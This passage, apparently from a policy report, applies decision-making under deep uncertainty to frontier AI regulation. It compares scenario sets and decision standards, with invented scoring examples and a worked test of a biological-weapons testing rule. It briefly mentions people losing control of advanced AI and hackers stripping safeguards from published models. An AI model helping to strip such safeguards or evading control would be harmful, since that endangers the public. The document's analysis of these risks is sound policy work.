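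The evidence on these gaps is thinner than the evidence on takeoff. In *TasteVal*, the models that Jaffe and Sherburn list as the current frontier all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The three models they exclude from the frontier trend, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, come from Chinese developers known for publishing their weights. This is consistent with a world where a few developers lead and open-weight models are some distance behind. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured one skill and weren't trying to survey the industry, so their chart can't reliably show how many developers lead or how many months the others are behind.

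A lead measured in months would be hard to interpret without knowing how fast capability is growing. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A year's lead is a factor of about 1.8 in capability if capability doubles every 14 months, but a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months. Fast takeoff can also create the lead. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead, while stealing model weights, or training a new model on a stronger one's answers, would let others catch up.

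### Paradigm

For most of the past decade, developers improved AI mainly by training larger models on more data. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They think this growth could continue until about 2030 before electricity shortages start to slow it. By then, training runs might use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did.

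Since 2024, developers have added a second source of progress by teaching models to reason in steps and letting them reason for longer before answering. They teach this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and training rewards the ones that work. Progress has been fastest in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and it is unclear how well the gains carry over to other areas. A third source could be a new method, such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience after its release.

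The threshold of 10^26 operations suits the first of these paradigms. Under the second, a developer can improve a model after the main training run, and a user can get better answers by paying for more computing time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Continual learning would undermine testing, since the model in use in June would no longer be the one the developer tested in January.

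In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn forced an earlier Claude model, Opus 5.0, to think much more between experiments. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with computing time but cost 53 percent more money. The gain equals about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, and the confidence interval includes no gain. Longer reasoning probably helps, but on this limited evidence it can't account for a multiplier that doubles every three months.

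Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in the computing used for reinforcement learning to slow by 2026, as that use approached the total available to developers. The leading models still improved quickly in 2026. Developers may have found more computing, used it better or changed their methods in unpublished ways, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. A rule that depends on one of these explanations could fail if another is correct.

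The paradigm also affects distribution. If progress keeps depending on enormous training runs, few organisations will be able to afford them. A new method that needs little computing could let a university laboratory build dangerous models, and most of those models would fall below the rule's threshold.

### What the published scenario sets vary

Several groups have written sets of AI futures for policymakers. The sets differ more in which uncertainties they vary than in their time horizons.

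CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two possible endings: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. Plateau, for example, can end with cheap, useful AI for everyone or with a wave of cyberattacks after hackers strip the safeguards from a published model. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates.

To build its scenarios, CFG's staff listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, such as whether powerful open-weight models exist and whether governments sign a binding treaty. Treating each factor as a yes or no gives 512 combinations. CFG discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and then revised the stories with 20 outside experts.

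CFG discarded some combinations that it should have kept. It assumed that, without a treaty, one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. But under CFG's own definitions, both are true if the front-runner is Chinese, so the filter removes that future by accident. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it assumed governments would not care enough, but governments could start racing long before automation arrives because they expect it. Finally, it set aside the possibility that a leading company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without the required protections, which anyone designing an if-then commitment would want to include.

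In the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, progress in AI capabilities stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Eight variants change the mix of abilities. In one, AI is capable but has a poor memory, and in another it is good at everything except physical work. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation and industry concentration as influences on progress but do not build separate scenarios around them. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly starts with slowed, continued and greatly accelerated progress, then uses other uncertainties to split these into five scenarios.

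*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios that differ in what governments do: a global system for halting AI, a US national project to build it first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It rates each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe, and only the halt has no "high" rating. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The ratings come from their own judgment, so they are better evidence of the argument than of the risks. For a US president, the first three scenarios are closer to policy choices than to outside uncertainties, but the government of a small country might have no control over any of the four.

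The Canadian set combines five levels of progress, three distributions and two levels of controllability (whether people can reliably make AI systems do what they intend). Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of the 30 possible combinations, favouring extreme futures because governments neglect them. They consider controllable superintelligence very unlikely, but included it because some companies are counting on it.

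| Scenario set | What it mainly varies | What it holds still or leaves aside |
|---|---|---|
| CFG | Speed of progress, concentration of developers, relations between states | Paradigm, except as a background assumption; companies that breach their own thresholds |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Level and mix of capabilities in 2030 | Distribution; government responses |
| Barnett and Scher | Government responses | Speed and paradigm as separate variables |
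| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Capability, controllability, number of leading actors | Paradigm; how quickly people adopt AI; the wider political context |

None of the four treats the paradigm as a separate variable. Their evidence on AI capabilities also predates the jump in the rate of progress that Jaffe and Sherburn found, which dates to December 2025. The Canadian workshop took place in March of that year, CFG stopped adding material in April, Barnett and Scher published in May, and the OECD's evidence on capabilities ends in October. A future in which AI stalls is still worth including, but AI would now have to stall at a higher level than any of these groups had in mind.

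### Choosing a small set that spans the space

Three values for each of the three uncertainties give 27 futures. Takeoff might be a stall, steady progress, or fast acceleration. Distribution might be one leader, a few leaders, or many developers with published weights. The paradigm might be large training runs, reinforcement learning with longer reasoning, or something new. An analyst with a computer model can run all 27, and many more in between, as RAND did for the water agency in Southern California.

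Without a model, people have to choose in advance which futures to consider. Nine of the 27 futures are enough to include every pairing of values, such as fast takeoff with many developers, if the analyst picks them so that no pairing occurs twice. Nine is a good number for a careful desk study, but a committee with a day to spend can probably discuss only about five, which is enough to include every value at least once but not every pairing. The choice should then depend on the policy. Each future should test it in a different way, and at least one should reveal its drawbacks if the danger never comes.

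| Future | Takeoff | Distribution | Paradigm | Trouble for the biological weapons rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long plateau | Stall | Many developers | Large training runs | Developers pay for years of tests that find nothing new |
| Patient reasoning | Steady | A few leaders | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Users make an approved model more capable by giving it more time |
| Runaway leader | Fast | One leader | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | The leader's models outgrow the safety margin between tests |
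| Cheap breakthrough | Steady | Many developers | Something new | Dangerous models fall below the size threshold |
| State race | Fast | A few leaders | Large training runs | Governments exempt their own projects |

A set of futures that varied only the speed of AI progress would miss most of this. Its users would see that six months between tests may be too long and shorten the interval, but they would never consider a future in which the dangerous model is too small for the rule to cover.

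Readers also tend to treat the middle scenario in an ordered set as the forecast. Hobbs and colleagues and CFG both decline to give probabilities, but a scenario named "Progress Continues" still sounds like the default. The middle scenario may not even describe a state that can last. In the Canadian set it is the "Precarious Precipice", in which AI is very capable but has not reached human level at everything. Cass-Beggs and da Mota merged slowing progress and fast progress in that scenario because people living through a slowdown couldn't rule out a breakthrough that would soon end it. Giving the futures names that don't form a scale, and listing them in no particular order, makes it harder for readers to pick out a middle one.

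Futures that the policy itself brings about are harder to allow for. The standoff that Barnett and Scher describe is stable only if each state can monitor its rivals' projects and could disrupt them. This requires security that stops terrorists but not foreign spies. A rule that forces developers to secure their model weights reduces the risk of theft, but it might also leave a rival government unable to see what is being developed, and frightened enough to attack or start a crash programme of its own. If one country slows its developers, others may use the time to overtake them, or may feel safe enough to slow down as well.

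In the four-part framing, such reactions belong with the relationships because they depend on which levers the government pulls. Analysts can account for them by writing two versions of each affected future. CFG did something similar after experts objected to its assumption that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Its Arms Race scenario now ends in either war or a long standoff. For the biological weapons rule, the state race future needs one version in which the rival adopts a similar rule and another in which it takes advantage of the delay.

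The plateau also needs two versions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that AI could level off because developers run into technical limits, or because governments agree to forbid anything more advanced. The two would look alike in most statistics. But in the second, if a government relaxed its rules because the plateau made that seem safe, it would remove what was keeping progress flat.

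## Deciding what counts as acceptable performance

A robust policy has to perform acceptably across many futures. People who agree on which futures to consider, and on what each policy would achieve in them, can still disagree about what is acceptable. Planners can use several standards to decide, and the choice of standard can change which policy they select.

### Five standards and their formulas

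In the table, u(a, s) is the score of policy a in future s, and higher scores are better. The lowest acceptable score is m, the planner's best guess about the future is s₀, and p(s) is the weight on future s.

| Standard | What to calculate for policy a | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case (maximin) | the minimum of u(a, s) over all s | Highest |
| Smallest maximum regret (minimax regret) | the maximum over all s of [best score of any listed policy in s − u(a, s)] | Lowest |
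| Satisficing | the number of futures where u(a, s) ≥ m, divided by the total number of futures | Highest |
| Info-gap robustness | the largest distance h such that u(a, s) ≥ m in every future within h of s₀ | Highest |
| Expected value | the sum over all s of p(s) × u(a, s) | Highest |

McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), break standards like these into three choices. The analyst decides what to record in each future (which could be the score, the regret, or only whether the policy passed), then which futures to use, and finally how to combine the results. Maximin records the score and uses only the worst future, so there is nothing to combine. Satisficing records whether the policy passed and averages the results over every future.

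The standards also differ in what they require of the scores. Satisficing needs only a judgment of pass or fail, and maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Regret subtracts scores and expected value averages them, so a gap of 20 points has to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Scores for AI policies come mostly from expert judgment, and few experts could guarantee that their scores meet this condition.

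### An invented example

Suppose a committee is comparing three AI policies in four futures. The policies and all the numbers are invented. Policy A sets light rules, B sets strict early limits, and C sets moderate rules that tighten when certain triggers are met. The expected values are based on a 70 percent chance of a plateau and a 10 percent chance of each of the other three futures.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast takeoff | New paradigm | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected value |
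|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 | 73.5 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 41.7 |
| C | 75 | 72 | 35 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 67 |

B wins under maximin because it has the highest worst score, 40. To find the regrets, the committee takes the best score in each future (90, 72, 45 and 42) and subtracts each policy's score from it. C's regrets are 15, 0, 10 and 4. C wins under minimax regret because its largest regret, 15, is smaller than the largest regret of any other policy. A wins under expected value. Each policy therefore wins under one of the standards, even though nobody has disputed the scores.

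The result of satisficing depends on where the committee sets the minimum. At a minimum of 40, B passes in all four futures and the others pass in two. At 35, B and C both pass in all four. At 50, A and C pass in two futures and B passes in only one.

B wins under maximin because its worst score is five points higher than C's, but it scores 35 points lower than C in a plateau and 22 points lower under steady progress. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, likewise finds that maximin often leads to overly conservative decisions.

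The choice of standard matters a great deal in some real cases and hardly at all in others. McPhail and colleagues applied a range of standards to three water-planning problems and counted how often two standards ranked a pair of options the same way. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98 percent of pairs for flood protection at Lake Como in Italy, but on only 46 percent for the water supply of Adelaide in Australia. Many of the Adelaide options had zero reliability in their worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal. AI policy could easily have the same problem, since a list of AI futures may include one where every available policy fails completely.

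McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the standard to the problem. If a city must not run out of water, its planners should ask whether each option passes or fails. If they also worry about paying for pipes and plants that nobody needs, regret is a better standard because it counts doing too much as well as doing too little. More severe failures justify giving more attention to extreme futures.

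A committee can also apply several standards at once, as *How robust is a robust policy?* recommends after comparing five on European energy policy. This takes little extra work once the committee has the scores. In the invented example, the committee would see that its choice between B and C is mostly about how much to give up in a plateau for slightly better protection in the worst case.

### How an unwanted option can change the winner

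Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, D, an emergency programme designed only for fast takeoff. It scores 90 in that future and 20 in each of the others. D does not rank first under maximin, minimax regret or expected value, so the committee might expect to drop it and carry on.

But D raises the best available score in fast takeoff from 45 to 90, which adds 45 points to the regret of every other policy in that future. C's largest regret rises from 15 to 55. B's largest regret is still the 50 points it loses in a plateau, so B is now the minimax regret choice, even though the scores of B and C have not changed.

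Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election, who loses but changes which of the others wins. In their example, 60 percent of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40 percent want only the tax. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax-only policy wins with 40 percent. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, mostly avoids this problem. Satisficing works in a similar way if a policy counts as approved in each future where it reaches a fixed minimum, because adding D can't change whether B or C reaches it.

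Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret in 2003 by arguing that leaders want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. That is a real concern for a minister. D also shows that a much better result in fast takeoff is possible, so the committee could try to build some of D into C. But regret is easy to manipulate as a rule for choosing, because opponents of C could defeat C by proposing an extreme policy that nobody intends to adopt. A committee that uses regret should therefore list only policies that someone could carry out, and check whether removing any of the losing policies changes the winner.

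### Info-gap theory and its critics

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which measures how wrong a best guess about the future could be before a policy stops being good enough. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) similarly recommend that people facing severe uncertainty settle on a "good enough" outcome, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

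The method works well when a building's designer has a reasonable estimate of the wind load and wants to know how much error the structure can tolerate. Its serious weakness under deep uncertainty is that it examines only futures near the best guess. Moshe Sniedovich argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) that the method is a simple case of maximin applied to a limited neighbourhood, and so can't deal with severe uncertainty. McPhail and colleagues left it out of their comparison for much the same reason. They add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

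In the invented example, if the minimum score is 45, A passes in a plateau and under steady progress, while B passes under steady progress and in fast takeoff. If steady progress is the best guess, A is more robust when the committee considers a plateau closer to it than fast takeoff, and B is more robust when the committee considers fast takeoff closer. The ranking therefore depends on a measure of distance between futures, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance from steady progress to fast takeoff. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, also say that the analyst has to justify the choice of starting point and distance measure.

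Defenders reply that the best guess is still the best information available, and that it is useful to know how far off it can be. The choice of method may make little practical difference in some cases, since Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite two comparisons in which info-gap and robust decision making gave similar, though not identical, results. But people arguing over AI policy disagree about the best guess itself. Those who expect a plateau and those who expect a fast takeoff would each calculate robustness around their own forecast, which brings back the deadlock these methods are meant to avoid.

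### The case for using probabilities anyway

Many decision theorists think the committee should simply estimate the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence about climate change does not determine precise probabilities. His advice is still to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values."

This position is stronger than it may sound, because the committee has to choose something, and its choice will fit some probabilities and not others. If the futures other than fast takeoff are equally likely, B has a higher expected value than C only if the chance of fast takeoff is above about 64 percent. The critics would say that a member who puts that chance at 20 percent but votes for B because of maximin is voting against her own beliefs. If she thinks the scores understate how bad the worst case would be, they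 would tell her to change the scores.

The main worry on the other side, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that the best policy on one estimate of the odds may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other estimates that the evidence does not rule out. In the example, if the three futures other than a plateau are equally likely, A beats C only when the chance of a plateau is above about 47 percent. Suppose half the committee puts that chance at 70 percent and the other half at 30. If they settle on 50 percent, which none of them believes, they will choose A, though it scores less than a point higher than C.

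Telling the committee about the 47 percent would be more useful, because members would then only have to decide whether a plateau is more or less likely than that, and they may agree. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that used probabilities this way. It showed which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of markets departing from textbook economics. Combining the tax with subsidies was better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

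Policymakers could also use a range of probabilities. If the chance of a plateau could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent, with the rest split evenly, C's expected value never falls below 51. B's can fall to 41.7 and A's to 40.5, so C has the highest minimum expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule still gives the most extreme estimates too much weight, since the ones in between don't affect the result.

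Planners can also use probabilities for some uncertainties and not for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each of 100 models of the climate and the economy. Across the models, it looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, because nobody knows how likely each model is to be right. An AI committee could similarly use a probability that a particular safety test gives a wrong result, without assigning one to a change of paradigm.

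### Whether the list of futures contains hidden weights

Satisficing gives every future the same weight when it counts futures, even though it appears to avoid probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that operational researchers admitted this about a similar standard in 1972. The researchers' measure of robustness gave the same answers as assuming that all outcomes were equally likely and assigning 1 to acceptable outcomes and 0 to the rest.

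The weights then depend on how the committee divides up the futures, so the ranking of A and B can change even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. With a minimum of 45, A and B each pass in two futures out of four. If the committee splits the plateau into two futures, one caused by technical limits and one by an international agreement, and the scores stay the same, A passes in three out of five and B in two. If it splits fast takeoff instead, B passes in three and A in two.

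This kind of duplication doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, but leaving out a future can. If the committee omits fast takeoff, A's largest regret is 12 and C's is 15, so minimax regret picks A. In practice, minimax regret can also give results close to those of equal weighting. In the water-planning cases, McPhail and colleagues found that minimax regret and a plain average over all futures agreed on at least 89 percent of pairs. They also agree in the invented example, where both pick C, which has the highest plain average at 55.

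One response is to count estimates of the odds instead of futures, and to prefer a policy that does acceptably on most of the estimates that fit the evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to weighting estimates like this because anyone who can say how likely each estimate is to be correct can average them into a single estimate, and so had precise probabilities all along. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that when the evidence is vague, there may be no correct precise estimate. The weights would then measure how many of the reasonable estimates support a policy, and would not be probabilities.

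They aren't sure this reply will persuade people, and they note that planners often call the odds "unknown", which implies that correct odds exist. The reply also doesn't help a committee that counts futures, because only one future will happen. They find it harder to defend such a committee against the charge that it relies on hidden probabilities.

Helgeson answers the critics differently, by questioning how much depends on the final decision rule. Standard decision theory starts from a finished table of policies, futures and results. Under deep uncertainty, much of the difficulty lies in making that table, and he thinks the planners' methods help most with this. They help people find policies that nobody had thought of and work out which differences between futures matter. Planners also revise the table as they go, examining the futures with first one policy in mind and then another, whereas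 decision theorists usually expect people to settle on one version of the table before choosing a policy.

Mogensen and Thorstad agree that the methods do much of this, but they don't think building the table can be cleanly separated from choosing from it. Designing a tool to display regret already involves a judgment about what makes a decision good. They seem to be right, and the critics are right that no list of futures is neutral. A committee therefore has to publish its list and check whether the preferred policy still wins after someone merges, splits, adds or removes futures, but it doesn't have to settle on one set of odds.

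### When the harm can't be undone

Averages make the most sense when later gains can make up for earlier losses, as when an insurer pays for a bad year out of several good ones. If people permanently lose control of advanced AI systems, or a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills a large share of humanity, later gains may never make up for the loss.

Regret is also a poor measure in such cases. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine discovering that it is too late to stop a runaway greenhouse effect from making the Earth uninhabitable. No available policy is better than any other, so every policy has zero regret, even though the outcome is plainly a catastrophe. They conclude that policies on global catastrophic risks need a fixed minimum standard that does not depend on which other policies are available.

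Expected value can favor C in the example if the committee gives the catastrophe a low enough score. If A's score in fast takeoff were below −60 instead of 5, C would have the higher expected value even with a 70 percent chance of a plateau. But the decision then depends on multiplying a disputed small probability by a disputed enormous loss. Committee members can agree that human extinction is unacceptable without settling whether it scores −60 or −6 million.

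The committee can therefore set a minimum, reject any policy that falls below it in any listed future, and use another standard to choose among the rest. Mogensen and Thorstad allow for this when they suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition rather than the whole decision. With a minimum of 35, the committee rejects A and D and keeps B and C. It might then pick C for its higher average, whether or not D was an option.

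With a minimum of 40, only B qualifies. A five-point change in the minimum can therefore determine whether the committee chooses strict early limits or moderate rules with triggers, so the committee should set the minimum before it sees the scores. The minimum should also describe harm in the world. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that a company's policies can meet its internal compliance standards and still fail under real-world shocks. A standard such as "no amateur can get step-by-step help with a biological weapon" is harder to check than "the developer completed its tests", but much closer to what people care about.

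A strict minimum treats a near miss and a disaster alike, since scores of 34 and 0 both fail. It also lets anyone block a policy by imagining a sufficiently terrible future. If the list includes a future in which every policy fails, the committee has to lower the minimum or look for the policy that fails least often. The committee also has to agree on which futures are too far-fetched to include, which is itself a rough judgment of probability. For these reasons, a strict minimum is best kept for irreversible harms, while regret or an average is good enough for mistakes that a later government could correct.

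### Scoring safety, access and power separately

People want AI policy to prevent catastrophe, but they may also want wide access to useful models and fear that one company or government will gain too much power. Suppose B's score of 45 in fast takeoff is the average of 80 for safety, 35 for access and 20 for freedom from concentrated power, and a rival policy scores 45 on all three. If safety gets half the weight and the other two objectives get a quarter each, B leads by 53.75 to 45. If freedom from concentrated power gets half the weight instead, B loses by 38.75 to 45. A committee that saw only the two averages of 45 would not know that the better policy depends on how it weights the objectives.

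Helgeson describes how water planners kept such objectives separate for four connected reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam. They wanted hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. They tested each way of operating the reservoirs in 1,000 simulated trials and used its tenth-worst result on each objective as its score. Then they looked for the Pareto set, the options that no other option can match on every objective and beat on at least one. They could discard everything outside that set without deciding how much hydropower to give up for flood protection.

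Choosing within the set still requires a trade-off. At Lake Como, storing more water for farms in summer raises the risk of flooding in the city of Como, and no scoring method changes that. Kwakkel and Haasnoot recommend exploring such trade-offs after the analysis instead of agreeing on weights beforehand, so that people can see what they would give up with each choice. The forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* similarly proposes using simulation models with several objectives for AI governance.

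Separate scores also let the committee set a minimum for each objective, which matters because some protections can themselves cause irreversible harm. If a government lets only one company build advanced AI to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, it may never get that power back. With a minimum of 30 on every objective, B would fail in fast takeoff because it scores 20 for freedom from concentrated power, even though it has the best safety score. The committee could then look for a version of B that shares control more widely. It would have had no reason to do so if it had seen only the 45.

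Analysts still influence the result through how they define each objective. Helgeson reports that even subtle changes in how planners set up the problem in the Red River study produced significantly different Pareto sets. In AI policy, for example, "access" could mean the number of people who can use a model or the number who can modify it, and a policy that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

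## Stress-testing policies and what has held up so far

A committee can't apply any of these standards until it knows how each policy would do in each future, and finding that out is the hardest part for AI policy. Analysts can run a policy through a computer model, ask experts to rate it, or have people write or act out what would happen. A computer model can cover thousands of futures, but it includes only the causes and effects someone programmed into it. Experts can rate anything, but nobody may be able to check their ratings for decades. A written story or acted-out exercise usually covers one future at a time, but in enough detail to show who would have to do what and whether they would want to.

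### Running a policy through many futures

Robust decision making starts with a policy that someone already favours. Analysts list the uncertain factors and give each one a range that includes every value they can't rule out. They simulate the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those values and mark each result as a pass or a fail. Then they look for the conditions that the failures share. They call this step scenario discovery, because they find the important scenarios in the results instead of writing them beforehand. They amend the policy to deal with those conditions, test it again in the same futures, and repeat until the decision makers can accept the remaining failures.

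RAND's test of the Southern California water plan followed this cycle, and two rounds of amendments cut the number of expensive futures from about 120 of the 200 to 25. The analysts showed the agency which climate would hurt it without having to say how likely a drier climate was. The agency then decided how much to pay for protection.

A small invented case shows how scenario discovery works. Under the biological weapons rule, developers test their models every six months. Suppose they must add protections once a model's measured ability reaches half the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model scores just under that trigger and keeps improving until the next test. Its true ability by then, as a share of the dangerous level, is

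c × e × 2^(t/D)

Here c is the trigger (0.5), t is the number of months between tests (6), and D is the number of months ability takes to double. The factor e corrects for tests that understate what a model can do, so an e of 1.2 means the model's ability is 20 percent higher than its score. The rule fails if the result is 1 or more.

If D is any whole number from 3 to 14 and e runs from 1.0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, there are 72 futures. The rule fails in 42 of them.

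An analyst might summarise the failures as "ability doubles in eight months or less". This description fits 36 futures, and the rule fails in 32 of them. The description's density, the share of the futures it fits that are failures, is 89 percent. Its coverage, the share of all 42 failures that it includes, is 76 percent. Changing "eight months" to "six months" raises the density to 100 percent but lowers the coverage to 57 percent.

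In nearly all the failures that the eight-month description misses, progress is slower, with ability doubling in nine months or more, but tests are so poor that models are at least 40 percent more able than their test scores suggest. Together, the two descriptions cover 41 of the 42 failures. With a dozen uncertain factors, nobody could spot such patterns by eye, so analysts use software. One common technique, the patient rule induction method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice in which failures are rare.

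The patterns suggest two amendments, which are to test more often and to set the trigger lower.

| Version of the rule | Failures in 72 futures |
|---|---|
| Test every six months, trigger at half the dangerous level | 42 |
| Test every three months, trigger at half | 14 |
| Test every six months, trigger at a quarter | 7 |
| Test every three months, trigger at a quarter | 0 |

The last version looks perfect, but it has a drawback when progress is slow. If ability doubles every 14 months and the tests are accurate, developers have to add protections about 28 months before a model becomes dangerous, instead of about 14.

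The formula also leaves out the cheap breakthrough, in which dangerous models are too small for the rule to cover and nobody tests them. Adding a yes-or-no factor for whether the rule covers the model doubles the number of futures to 144, and even the best version fails in 72 of them. A computer test can therefore make a policy look robust because the analyst left out what would break it. The counts also aren't probabilities, so although the original rule fails in 58 percent of the first 72 futures, it doesn't necessarily have a 58 percent chance of failing.

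### Whether anyone has done this for frontier AI

Nobody seems to have published a full computational study of frontier AI safety policy. The nearest work addresses different questions. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2026) combines participants' views of AI policies, experts' estimates of what the policies would cost, and a language model's assessment of how much harm people would expect each one to prevent. It then uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and improves on good candidates, to find promising combinations of policies. It varies the weight given to cost, public opinion and harm, which helps explore disagreements about values. But its published summary doesn't describe testing the combinations against different futures for AI.

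*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes PolicyCast, which uses data on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to test how well language models predict whether a policy will pass and whom it will affect. Both predictions would be useful to a government, but they don't show whether the policy would protect anyone.

There are several proposals for the missing study. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay in a forum series on deep uncertainty, suggests an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors such as governments, companies, civil society groups and individual users follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would find the futures in which current policy does badly and search for combinations of measures that do better there. They would then retest the best combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The essay also warns against using a standard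 economic model in which everyone is rational and has perfect foresight, since people in a fast takeoff might well panic.

The more recent *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes a shared open-source model that think tanks could adapt, perhaps with help from a specialist consultancy. Its author had not seen anyone do such modelling for AI governance. Its examples are much more specific than "fast takeoff". If China attacks Taiwan, for instance, the consequences depend on whether the chip factories survive, how many chips the United States has stockpiled, and whether the Dutch government can be persuaded to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The author also warns that if think tanks all rely on one model, they could all make the same mistake.

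Academic work has also called for more simulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes it as one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends first checking that a model can reproduce behaviour people have already observed, then treating its results as hypotheses. That check is the main obstacle, because nobody has records of how companies and governments behave during an AI takeoff, whereas water engineers can compare their models with decades of river records. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), even the influential models for forecasting AI progress have not had systematic independent testing.

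A model of the whole AI world would therefore rest largely on guesses about how its actors behave. Modeling a single rule is a more promising start. The 72 futures above fit in a spreadsheet, and a regulator could replace the invented ranges with its own data on test errors and the pace of progress.

### Asking experts to score the options

The think tank CFG has tested AI policies against several futures by asking people instead of running a model. Its *AI Preparedness* starts with more than forty options, drawn mainly from earlier research by CFG and its partners, and looks for those that would strengthen Europe's position in all five of CFG's scenarios.

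Seven staff members separately rated each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They also noted the scenarios in which the option would be particularly valuable and any in which it could backfire. Each person said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes. If three or more raters saw a serious downside in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial but did not automatically reject it.

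CFG rated six of the twenty as very urgent:

- a single EU framework for capital markets, so that AI companies can raise money more easily
- AI experts in government, on pay close to what industry offers
- special zones with faster permits for AI data centres
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure
- research on making AI models, especially open-weight ones, harder to misuse
- basic research on AI safety

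The first and third of these are mainly about competitiveness. More data centres may give Europe bargaining power in every scenario, but they could also intensify an AI race. "Robust" here means robust for Europe's strategic position, so someone mainly concerned with preventing catastrophe would need to score the options again.

CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on judgment, that the list is not exhaustive, and that the method doesn't capture how options affect one another. The last limit is serious because CFG also says the options work as a system and warns governments not to pick and choose. If it is right, separate scores can't show how well a government would do with only half of the options. The list of urgent measures also changes in the conclusion, where CFG names six that can't wait but replaces AI experts and misuse research with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position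 in the chip industry.

A bigger problem is that the same organisation wrote the scenarios, helped write the source research and scored the options, so a blind spot could go unnoticed throughout. For example, because the scenarios don't vary the paradigm, no option could score lower for depending on the current one. CFG's notes on the twenty options describe how useful each would be in each scenario, but never describe an option doing harm. Perhaps CFG had already dropped the harmful ones, but readers can't tell because it doesn't list the rejected options or show where the raters disagreed. Adding outside raters, including some who oppose the measures, would make the exercise much more convincing with little extra effort.

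### Writing out what happens next

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the fast-takeoff story *AI 2027*, recommends a test that takes less work. The writer tries to produce a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone in the story would gain by doing something else. If a proposal is only a pleasant phrase, such as "democratic development of AI", the writer soon finds nothing to put in the story.

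Liability law is the group's most useful example. If developers have to pay for the harm their AI causes, they should take more care. But suppose it is 2027 and the leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fifty-fold. The company isn't sure the system is safe, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. It must choose between carrying on, which risks losing control of the system, and stopping, which means losing its lead. Liability may have discouraged some risky product launches earlier in the story, but the prospect of a lawsuit has little influence on this choice, since a court case could take years and the company thinks it has two months.

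The result depends on the scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, courts will still be there to make companies pay, and liability could do a great deal of good. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that a measure can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. It suggests that supporters of a modest measure write a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how implausible they had to make it.

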